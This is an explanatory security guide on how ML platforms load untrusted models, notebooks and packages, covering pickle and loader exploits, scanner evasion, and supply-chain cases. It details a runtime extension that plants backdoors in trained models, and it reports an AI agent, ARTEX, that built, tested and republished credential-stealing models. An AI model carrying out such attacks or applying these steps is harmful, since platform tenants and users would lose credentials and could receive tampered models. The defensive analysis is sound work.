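A cache can also hold code that nobody has agreed to run. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Transformers, a widely used model library. The library copied a Python file from the repository into a local cache before checking whether the user trusted it. It did not run the file without consent, but another program that imported modules from the same cache might, so the inventory should include every program that reads from that cache.

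### Checking the inventory against logs

The best way to test the inventory is to upload a harmless, uniquely named file of each type and search every machine's file-access logs for those names. Each process that opened a file should have a row in the inventory. The team can then upload a damaged copy and count the retries, and delete a cached preview to see what happens when someone visits the page.

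After that, the team records which programs each worker starts and which addresses it contacts during a normal week. Elastic recommends listing the processes that parse untrusted datasets or models and investigating any unexpected program they start, especially command shells and download tools. Elastic sells monitoring software, but an operator can follow this advice with other tools. It also warns that an attacker's commands may appear under the worker's legitimate account, so a search for unfamiliar users could miss them.

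Process logs can miss two of the mechanisms above. A template expression can run entirely inside the worker's existing Python process, and an HDF5 reference produces only a file read. To catch these, the team needs to compare the files a worker opens with the few directories it needs to read. Network logs and the control plane's audit log help the team see what a submission does next. For example, if the preview worker contacts the image registry, either the list is missing a row or an intruder is using the worker.

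A week of monitoring that finds no new place where submissions execute is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because a parser for a rare format leaves no trace until someone uploads a file in that format. Test uploads therefore have to cover every format the platform accepts, including those no tenant has used for months.

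## Judging model files and the code that loads them

On the example platform, the model server opens a tenant's model every time it starts, using a credential that can read every tenant's storage. Any loading code, meaning code in the model file or beside it in the repository that runs when someone opens the model, runs with the same access. How much of it can run depends mainly on the file format and the settings of the library that opens the file, and the operator can choose both.

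### How a pickle file runs code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, but a program that loads the model also has to rebuild the structure around them. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for doing this. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. When the author saves the model, each object in it can supply a function that will recreate it, along with the function's arguments. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file.
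2. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python works through the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results in a stack.
3. Some instructions add a number or a piece of text to the stack. Others import a function by name, or call it with arguments from the stack.
4. At the end, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded model.

A legitimate file might name a function that arranges stored weights into a table, but an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands instead, and Python will call it. The call happens in the third step, before the loader has returned anything for the platform to inspect. The file's remaining instructions can still produce a working model, so the predictions may look normal.

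People have publicly warned about pickle since 2011, but it is convenient and remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model in March 2025. About 21% offered no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. An operator who refuses pickle will turn away many models that tenants have good reasons to use.

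### Python files beside the model

Hugging Face's Transformers library can build a common type of model from a configuration file that gives details such as the number of layers. A new design may need code that the library doesn't have, which its author adds to the model's repository as Python files. If the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true, the library downloads and imports these files, which run with all the privileges of the program that loaded the model.

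*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models come with custom code. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had it. Almost two-thirds of these models generate text, so a platform that serves language models should expect to encounter them. On PyTorch Hub, all 26 repositories relied on custom code.

Many Python files in a repository are leftovers or utilities that the loader never uses. Siddiq and colleagues therefore started from the files that a loader imports first and traced which others these could reach. Across the study's five model-sharing sites, 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run when a model is loaded. The true number may be somewhat higher, because this kind of tracing can miss imports that a program chooses while it is running.

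The researchers also ran ClamAV and three scanners made for model files, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None reported anything in the code that could run at load. A clean result from these tools is poor evidence that the code is safe, because they mainly examine saved model files and not the Python source beside them.

General-purpose code analysers such as Bandit and CodeQL produced many findings, but most were weak coding habits. Bandit flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories, and 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition is false. Over 98% of CodeQL's findings were comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret. Even YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, mostly matched the signature of a file format for 3D graphics.

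A fourth tool, Semgrep, found more serious problems, with many cases of unsafe pickle loading and of text being executed as code. An honest author can do both carelessly, so these aren't counts of attacks either. They still help an operator decide which repositories to review by hand. After a review, the operator should pin the model to the exact revision reviewed, so that later changes by the author, or by someone who has taken over the author's account, aren't loaded.

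Setting `trust_remote_code` to false should stop repository code from running, but recent bugs have let it run anyway. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a critical flaw in Transformers before version 5.3.0 that let a malicious configuration file make the library fetch and run Python code from a repository the attacker chose. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-4372* adds that this bypassed the user's setting. Deleting every Python file from the tenant's upload would not have prevented the attack, because the code came from a different repository.

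vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, has had the same trouble repeatedly. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010*, versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 could run a repository's code at start-up with the option switched off. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* reports a later case, in which the code for two particular models had the option permanently set to true, whatever the user chose. With this record, an operator should keep the option off but plan for the possibility that repository code will run.

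Some users also misunderstand the option. Siddiq and colleagues examined more than 600 developer discussions and found that some people believed it only allowed the library to load metadata, while others confused it with pinning a revision.

### Keras layers and TensorFlow graphs

Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes a model as a series of layers. Most are standard, but a Lambda layer lets the model's author use any Python function as a layer. To save a Lambda layer, Keras stores the function's bytecode, the compiled form that Python executes, in the model file. Anyone who loads the file may then run the author's function. Keras has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks the loading of such functions.

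TensorFlow's SavedModel format contains no pickle instructions. It stores the model as a graph of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and TensorFlow runs them when a query arrives. Some operations do more than arithmetic, and *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2026) sorts the dangerous ones into four groups: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network and receiving it. Many of these have legitimate uses, such as loading data or debugging, so TensorFlow's developers can't easily remove them.

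Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 1,083 TensorFlow functions that persist in a saved model in *My model is malware to you*. They used 20 of these to build four test attacks, which included leaking a file and opening a command shell. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the attacks. Guardian, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, does report a SavedModel if it contains an operator that isn't part of standard TensorFlow, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*. That rule doesn't cover the misuse of standard operators.

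A graph can also reach TensorFlow without anyone uploading a file. TensorFlow's developers warn that its server for distributed computing has no login by default and executes any graph it receives without checking it. They intend it for internal networks only, but on the example platform every tenant's notebook is on the internal network.

Because these operations run when the model answers a query, loading a model without incident in a test does little to show that it is safe. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found 41 malicious models in various formats on Hugging Face. The harmful behaviour appeared during loading in 22 of them, and only once the model was in use in the other 19.

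### Six flaws in loaders that promised safety

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines whether the options presented as safer actually are. It covers five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). Hugging Face was the only hub with documented security scanning. Most of the others left security to the framework or the user.

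Digregorio and colleagues concentrated on two products that advertise security and can still restore a complete model. These were Keras in safe mode and Skops, which saves scikit-learn models and asks the user to approve any unfamiliar object types before it loads them. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain text data format. By studying the source code, the researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each product, that all allowed a malicious file to run arbitrary code.

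The first flaw in Keras was that its loader accepted ordinary Python functions from outside Keras as if they were layers. The developers limited imports to trusted modules in version 3.9, but the researchers then found they could misuse functions inside those modules, including one that switched safe mode off. The third flaw was that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format.

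Google's security team at first declined to fix the HDF5 problem, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the old format in version 3.11.3.

Two of the Skops flaws arose because the names the library checked did not match the functions it used, so a user could approve something harmless and get something else. In the third, a feature for documenting models silently switched to a pickle-based loader for some files. Version 0.12.0 fixed the first two flaws, and version 0.13.0 fixed the third.

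JSON cannot execute anything by itself, but in both products it contained the names of Python functions and classes, which the loader looked up and used, much as pickle does. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. Their conclusion is convincing for formats that rebuild Python objects but applies less to formats that store only numbers. The fixes protect only users who install them, and the researchers found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

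The researchers also ran a survey to find out how safety labels affect users. Sixty-two people completed it, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. Participants looked at pairs of short scripts that differed in one setting and rated how comfortable they would be running each with a shared model.

| | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
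| Keras safe mode: average comfort out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Keras safe mode: worried about arbitrary code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights-only: average comfort out of 10 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| PyTorch weights-only: worried about arbitrary code | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Another 39 of the 53 said that a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable. Some of this confidence is reasonable, since both settings block the most obvious attacks. Oddly, participants were more comfortable with safe mode than with weights-only loading, which permits much less. The word "safe" may be part of the reason, but they had also read in the survey that weights-only loading might require importing shared code, which is a real risk. The sample was small and came from social media and professional contacts, so it gives only a rough idea of what practitioners believe.

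### Formats that leave less to execute

Weights-only loading is PyTorch's restricted way of opening a pickle file and has been the default since version 2.6. The loader still follows pickle's instructions but imports only functions on a short list, which excludes the operating-system commands that ordinary pickle attacks depend on.

It also excludes some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed a function that isn't on the list. Library developers sometimes respond by turning the restriction off, as the developers of flair, a text-processing library, did so that its own models would load. An operator therefore has to check both which version of PyTorch is installed and how each library calls it.

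A restricted loader can have bugs too. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a PyTorch flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory, and potentially run code, even with weights-only loading on. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores weights and has no instructions for calling functions. Its loader therefore has much less to interpret, and the format has had independent security audits, though a parser bug is still possible. The weights are also useless without a program that defines the model's structure. If that program comes from the same repository, an attacker can put hostile code in it without changing the weights, which is a larger risk than a parser bug. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors file, so the loader should be unable to fall back on it.

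ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, stores a model's calculation as a graph, along with its weights. The graph uses a limited set of predefined operators, so it cannot contain Python code and usually needs no separate model code. External libraries can add operators, however, and running a tenant's operator means running the tenant's code. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse some ONNX features in particular settings, but knew of no real attacks. ONNX works better for running a model than for training it further, and many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it.

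Apache Spark's developers recommend checking a file's digital signature. This can reveal that someone altered the file after its publisher signed it, but it doesn't establish that the file is safe, because a hostile publisher can sign a malicious file.

### Which formats to accept

The table applies this to the example platform, where the tenants are strangers to each other. A company whose jobs have access to very little could be more permissive.

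| Format | What its author can get executed | What remains a concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib, cloudpickle or dill, unrestricted | Any Python function | Everything the job can reach | Refuse, or treat as an untrusted program |
| PyTorch file, weights-only | Functions on a short list | Loader bugs; separate model code | Accept with version 2.10.0 or later |
| Safetensors | Nothing by design | Parser bugs; separate model code | Accept and prefer |
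| ONNX | Predefined operators | Parser bugs; added operators | Accept without tenant-supplied operators |
| XGBoost JSON | Nothing by design | Parser bugs; a pickle file supplied to resume training | Accept the JSON file only |
| Keras `.keras`, safe mode on | Standard layers and registered custom objects | Further flaws in safe mode | Treat as an untrusted program |
| Keras HDF5, complete model | Python functions in Lambda layers | Old versions that ignore safe mode | Refuse, or ask for the weights alone |
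| TensorFlow SavedModel | File and network operations | Harm that begins only with a query | Treat as an untrusted program |
| Skops | Types that the user has approved | Mistaken approvals; old versions | Treat as an untrusted program |
| Python files in the repository | Anything | Everything the job can reach | Treat as an untrusted program |

Treating a model as an untrusted program means running its loader in isolation, with access only to what the tenant could already use. If the operator refuses a format, tenants will need a way to convert their models. Conversion must open the original file, so it carries the same risk as loading it and shouldn't run in a worker with access to other tenants' data.

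"Separate model code" is the concern most likely to be overlooked, because the model file looks fine. The platform can deal with it by supplying its own code for common model types and accepting only weights and a checked configuration from the tenant. Few repositories contain custom code, so this covers most requests and leaves the unusual models for stricter treatment.

### Blocklists and allowlists

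Scanners can help with the formats that remain. Most inspect a file without running it. Some raise an alarm if the file uses any function on a blocklist of known dangerous functions, while others raise an alarm if it uses any function that isn't on an allowlist of known acceptable ones. An attacker can get past a blocklist by finding a dangerous function that its developers missed among the many in Python and its add-on libraries. An allowlist avoids this problem but rejects harmless models that use unusual functions.

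Neither list can classify every function correctly, because some functions are harmless or dangerous depending on what the file does with them. For example, ModelScan and PickleScan both block a standard Python function for looking up an object's attributes, even though ordinary models routinely use it.

Kellas and colleagues tried to make allowlists less rigid. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses a machine-learning library's source code to determine which functions the library's models should need, and permits only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

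Ali and Case's ModelShield instead loads and runs each model while recording its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm when these match a harmful pattern, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. Ali and Case compared it with the other tools on PickleBall's test set. They also used it to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026. It found 41 malicious models, and they checked how many of these the static scanners would have caught.

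| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 | Caught on Hugging Face, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 (93%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because those 41 models are the ones it found. It detected 47 out of 84, but 23 of the 37 it missed ran without doing anything harmful, and most of these only printed a message. Another five needed software that wasn't installed, and ModelShield detected them once it was installed. Fickling, an allowlist scanner, did badly on the test set largely because it couldn't read the files.

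ModelScan's drop from 89% on the test set to 29% on Hugging Face is more worrying for an operator. Attackers on a live site have a reason to avoid the functions that scanners block, and several of the 41 models used functions or file types that ModelScan and PickleScan didn't cover. Ali and Case also tried 29 published evasion techniques. ModelShield detected all 29, and ModelAudit, the best static scanner, detected 19.

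*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast between old and new attacks. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 known malicious models but none of 3,000 newly adapted ones. The 3,000 came from three techniques applied to 1,000 models each, so the scanners missed three techniques rather than 3,000 independent attacks. Fickling flagged all 3,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 ordinary models, so its alarms barely distinguish malicious models from ordinary ones. PyTorch's weights-only loader stopped about two-thirds of the adapted models and rejected only 54 of the ordinary ones.

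Running a model to test it can miss hostile behaviour that appears only on a particular input or date, or that needs software the test machine lacks. The scanner is also a place where an attacker's code can run, since it runs every hostile file it receives. Speed is less of an obstacle, as ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy can handle about 4,856 models a day.

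### How many alarms are real

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads a day, one of which is malicious. Its scanner detects 95% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is real.

In general, if m is the share of uploads that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is md / (md + (1 − m)f). When malicious files are rare, the false-alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does. Perfect detection would raise it only to one in 101, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 12.

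If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, the 101 daily alarms take almost 17 hours. Reviewers who find nothing in a hundred files in a row are likely to start approving files quickly, and the one malicious file looks much like the rest. The scanner would also miss a malicious upload about every 20 days.

These numbers are invented, but measured ones look similar. Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models and combined the results. The scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight of them as malicious, about one in every 71 flagged. ModelShield detected five of the eight. The share of malicious models was higher than in the invented example, but so was the combined false-alarm rate, at almost 6%.

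A 95% detection rate also offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If they upload 14 different malicious files and the scanner has an independent 95% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

The independence assumption favours the defender. All four static scanners in the comparison are available to anyone, so an attacker can test files privately and upload only one that passes. The scanner will then almost certainly miss that file, whatever its detection rate on a test set. Limiting uploads per account and banning repeat offenders hinder attackers who test files by uploading them, but not those who test privately first.

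A scanner is still worth running because it stops copies of known attacks with little effort, and scanner developers tend to add new attack techniques once researchers publish them. The operator should therefore scan stored models again after each scanner update. The scan has to finish before any other worker opens the file, or malicious code may run before the scanner flags it.

The operator also needs a separate label for files that no scanner can read. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test exploits to Hugging Face several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a Lambda layer that did nothing.

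## Tracing how hostile code, notebooks and packages spread

Scanners check a file's contents, but people usually decide whether to run it based on who published it. Attackers can use that trust to spread hostile code far beyond the account that uploaded it.

Suppose a tenant on the example platform loads a malicious model, and its code steals the tenant's access token. The attacker uses the token to alter a model that 30 other tenants load every night. One of those tenants regularly packages the model into a container image for the shared registry. The platform's build worker then copies the hostile code into the image, and every job that starts from that image runs it. Only the first tenant was careless, since the others ran something that had worked for months and came from a publisher they had good reason to trust.

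### Posing as a known publisher

In May 2026 a malicious repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) explains that the repository imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release, and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

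Safer file formats would not have helped, because the victims ran the script themselves. The attackers could also change what the script did without touching the repository, since the command was on another site.

HiddenLayer reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads and no count of infected machines, so the 244,000 on the site's counter is a poor guide to the number of victims. An operator who exempted popular models from review to save time would not have reviewed this one.

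Jobs on the example platform run on Linux, where the script did nothing. But a tenant who tried it on a Windows laptop could have lost their platform account token.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account. The repositories used the names of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and the account had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery. Fake models that attract less attention may well stay online longer than one at the top of a public list.

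Impersonators also use package indexes. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes two packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, that posed as tools from Alibaba's cloud business. The packages loaded a model file that contained the hostile code, so someone reading only the Python source could easily miss it.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be a small Llama language model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found that the files contained a credential stealer and no model weights. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

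The fake model could run the same code in several ways, including through Python files beside the model and two pickle files. The code collected any Kubernetes service-account token and the container's environment variables, where operators often keep passwords. It uploaded the results to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, so limiting model servers' network access to Hugging Face would not have blocked the theft. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing these servers to download from the hub but not to write to it.

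The agent exposed its own data first. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run sent its OpenAI key, database password and task list to Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a loader would respond. Five hours after the first model, the same account, now under a different name, published another without weights or pickle files. Hugging Face gave no warning about this model, whose code searched for settings that suggest it was targeting a particular model-serving platform.

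Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. The campaign was clumsy, but the agent could test a loader, change its approach and publish again within an afternoon. Reviewers who block one fake model can expect a different version soon.

### Names that change hands

People and programs usually refer to a Hugging Face model by a two-part name that starts with the publisher's account name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted the account. If the new owner uploads a model under the old model's name, every program that still requests that name will get the new model.

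The takeover of a deleted account name is hardest to notice after a transfer. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so existing programs keep working. If someone else then registers the deleted name, the redirect stops and those programs receive that person's model. Users never see an error. If the original owner had deleted the models instead of transferring them, the programs would have failed first, which would have warned users.

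Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms offered models whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts, and Google had marked the ones on Vertex AI as verified for deployment. Unit 42 registered abandoned account names and uploaded models that connected back to its own servers. When it deployed these models through the two platforms, it gained access to the machines serving them. On Vertex AI, it reached a container that had limited access to the rest of the customer's environment.

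Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. Some references were in default settings and example notebooks, which people copy without much thought. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared, and now blocks their deployment. Unit 42 still considers anyone who fetches a model by name alone to be at risk.

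A program that tries to load a model from a local folder can load a stranger's model instead. Many loading functions accept either a local path or a hub name, and they look on the hub if the local folder doesn't exist. The security company Checkmarx found that "checkpoints", a common name for the folder where people save models, was available as a Hugging Face username, and registered it to keep attackers from using it. A program that expects a local model should have hub downloads switched off.

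### Poisoned dependencies

An attacker who steals a publisher's current credentials can publish under an existing name without waiting for it to become free. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials and files. LiteLLM is a Python library for calling language models from different companies, with 15 to 20 million installs a week.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces these releases to a publishing token that leaked through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that Trivy was compromised on 19 March and that a third project, Telnyx, published malicious releases on 27 March. A poisoned package steals tokens from the developers who install it, which the attackers can use to poison more packages.

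PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first malicious upload. By then, the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI compared these downloads with normal traffic and estimated that 40–50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest. The number of affected machines must be smaller than the number of downloads, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

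If jobs on the example platform install the newest version of such a library 20 times an hour, a similar attack would reach about 50 jobs before the quarantine, all of which would have the shared storage credential.

### A hostile extension inside the training program

Code that steals credentials has to send them somewhere, which gives the operator a chance to notice. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a hostile extension that avoids that risk by tampering only with the model.

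The extension works inside a machine-learning runtime, the program that runs a model's calculations. Runtimes accept extensions because each type of chip needs its own support code, and they often give extensions direct access to memory because copying the data would be slow. In ONNX Runtime's training mode, an extension can read and change a model's weights and its gradients, which determine how training will next adjust the weights.

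The main attack plants a backdoor, so that an image classifier gives a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. It needs a partner outside the platform who can add an image to the training data:

1. The partner adds a trigger, such as a white square, to an image x and gives it the wrong label. The partner also adds a faint pattern c that looks like noise and that the extension already knows. The finished image is x + αc, where α is a small number.
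2. During training, the extension computes a score for each image by multiplying it with c, pixel by pixel, adding up the results and dividing by ‖c‖². The score is close to 0 for ordinary images and close to α for the marked one. Cropping and colour changes don't hide the pattern, because it covers the whole image.
3. The extension removes the pattern, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger instead. It then inserts the image into later batches of training data, 200 times in all, and multiplies its gradients by five.
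4. Once the model is in use, anyone who adds the trigger to an image gets the attacker's chosen answer.

An image that appears 200 times at five times the usual strength has roughly the effect of 1,000 normal appearances, so poisoning 0.02% of the data has the effect of poisoning 20%. The table shows how often the trigger worked after training with a single poisoned image. Rahaman and colleagues tested a visible white square and a slight warping of the image that people would not notice as triggers.

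| Image collection | White square alone | White square with extension | Warping alone | Warping with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Two filters for finding poisoned training data caught most of the images with a white square when those images made up 2.5% of the data, but missed the single image every time.

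In another attack, the extension hid a language model's training settings in its finished weights, where an outsider who knew the secret could read them. This worked without error in all 57 runs and hardly affected the model's performance. The settings can take weeks of computing to find, so a competitor might want them.

These are laboratory results, and the backdoor works only if the victim both installs the extension and trains on the partner's image. Extensions also get the most access in ONNX Runtime, while PyTorch and Nvidia's TensorRT expose less. None of five malware scanners identified the extension as malicious, but Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that no public detection rules cover this type of program, so the scanners had no rules to match it against.

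An attacker has most reason to secretly alter a model when it does important work, such as detecting fraud for a bank. On the example platform, the greatest exposure comes from extensions in the standard container image, because every tenant's job loads them. The operator should include as few extensions as possible in that image and turn off extension interfaces that nobody uses.

### Build accounts

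Software projects test and publish their code on build runners, machines that carry out the steps in a project's workflow files. These runners often run changes that outsiders have proposed, much as a machine-learning platform runs its tenants' submissions. In 2023, the researcher John Stawinski showed that running such changes could give an attacker control over PyTorch's releases, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*.

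Stawinski and a colleague, Adnan Khan, started by correcting a typo in PyTorch's files. As Willison (2024) explains, this made them contributors, so PyTorch's runners would test their later proposals without anyone's approval. Some of these runners persisted between jobs, so the researchers' program could wait on a runner for a more trusted job and copy that job's token.

From there the two researchers reached credentials for more than 93 repositories and keys that could upload PyTorch releases. They had enough automation accounts to propose a change to PyTorch with one and approve it with another. They reported the problem to Meta in August 2023 without altering the software. PyTorch's maintainers added controls but did not adopt the researchers' simplest suggestion, to require approval for all outside contributors. Legit Security's *GitHub, PyTorch and More Organizations Found Vulnerable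 to Self-Hosted Runner Attacks* reports that the two also found vulnerabilities at TensorFlow and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

In December 2024, criminals attacked Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, through its build system. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how they tampered with a cache of files that the build system reuses to save time. The build system then put their cryptocurrency-mining code into two releases and published them in the normal way. The attackers published two more releases using an old publishing token that nobody had revoked.

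The first malicious Ultralytics release was available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). PyPI was then working on a quarantine system and a faster way for researchers to report malware, and both were in use by the time of the LiteLLM attack in 2026. The shorter exposure in that attack suggests these measures help, though these are only two incidents.

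An intruder inside a model hub could do similar damage by altering popular models directly. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that, after the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain. An operator can say this with confidence only if it has a record of what each file should contain and the intruder could not change that record.

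On the example platform, the operator should give the build worker its own account and start every build on a fresh machine, with no files from earlier tenants' builds. Bots that convert models or update dependencies need the same precautions if they can write to many repositories.

### Notebooks

Notebooks divide code into blocks called cells. When a user runs a cell, the notebook server sends the cell's code to a separate process called the kernel. The code can read the user's files, use any access tokens in the session and call other services under the job's workload identity.

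People share notebooks as tutorials, and users often run all the cells at once. The notebook author's code then runs with the user's credentials, and a hostile line is easy to miss in a long notebook or a collapsed cell. If the server keeps home directories between sessions, the code can also leave a start-up file that runs every time the user returns, even after they delete the notebook.

Notebooks save their output so that readers can see charts and tables without running any code. This output can include HTML and JavaScript. Because users also run code from the notebook page, a hostile script running there could execute new cells as the reader.

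Jupyter, the most common notebook software, removes active content such as scripts from output unless the user trusts the notebook. It computes a keyed hash of each trusted notebook with the user's secret key, so a file from someone else doesn't count as trusted. But a user can mark a notebook as trusted without reading it. Jupyter also trusts any output that the user's own session produces, so if a user runs a stranger's cells, the scripts in the new output run too.

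A platform that displays notebooks on its own pages doesn't automatically get this protection. Its preview worker has to remove active content, and the platform should serve the result from a separate web domain, where any script the worker missed can't use the reader's login.

**Hidden execution order.** Users can run notebook cells in any order, and the kernel keeps the effects of earlier cells even after someone edits or deletes them. For example, a deleted cell may have replaced the function that loads models. The remaining code looks harmless, but it will use the replacement until the kernel restarts. Saved output doesn't prove what the code does either, because anyone can edit the file to show a successful security check that never ran. A reviewer should clear the output, restart the kernel and run the cells from top to bottom in an isolated job without credentials.

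**Install commands.** Hosted notebooks often begin with a cell that installs packages, because each session starts from a clean image. Unless the cell specifies package versions, it installs the latest ones each time it runs, so a malicious release can reach a notebook that nobody has edited for a year.

Google Colab, a hosted notebook service, was the first to detect the Ultralytics attack, according to Plushcap's summary of Snyk's account. Colab's automatic abuse detection flagged suspicious activity within hours of the first malicious release. Cryptocurrency mining is fairly easy to spot because it uses a lot of processing power. A package that reads one token and sends it away would be much harder to detect by the same means.

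**Shared servers.** On a machine with several users, the notebook kernel usually listens on local network ports and accepts commands signed with a key stored in a file. Another user who can read that file can run code in the session. If ordinary users can write to a shared package folder, one of them can alter a library that everyone imports. Separate system accounts and private home directories prevent both attacks, but separate containers are better for tenants who don't know each other. JupyterHub's shared web domain weakens the browser's protections between users and needs a separate fix.

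### Which defences would have worked

Several common defences restrict which version of a file a job can load or where the file can come from. The table shows how well they would have worked in the cases above. A pin fixes the exact version, and the table assumes that the user chose that version before the attack.

| Case | Exact pin | Three-day wait | Check of publisher or build record | Reading the source |
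|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | No, it was hostile from the start | Yes, though perhaps not for the six earlier repositories | Yes, if only OpenAI's account is acceptable | Yes |
| Reused model name | Yes | Only if someone reports it in time | Yes, if the check covers more than the name | Only if the hostile part is readable |
| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes | No, the project had not yet adopted build records | Yes, if someone read the published package |
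| Hostile runtime extension | No, if it was hostile from the start | Unlikely | No | Difficult |
| Ultralytics, first two releases | Yes | Yes | No, the records were genuine | No, the build system added the code later |
| Ultralytics, last two releases | Yes | Yes | Yes, the records were missing | No, the repository did not match the release |

**Pinning** works best against later changes to something that was safe when the user chose it. For a model, the pin should be a commit hash, which identifies the exact contents of a repository. If someone takes over the name and uploads different files, the hash will not match and the download will fail. A version label is weaker because its owner can point it to different code. In the Trivy attack, intruders redirected 76 of 77 version labels for one Trivy tool to malicious code, according to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

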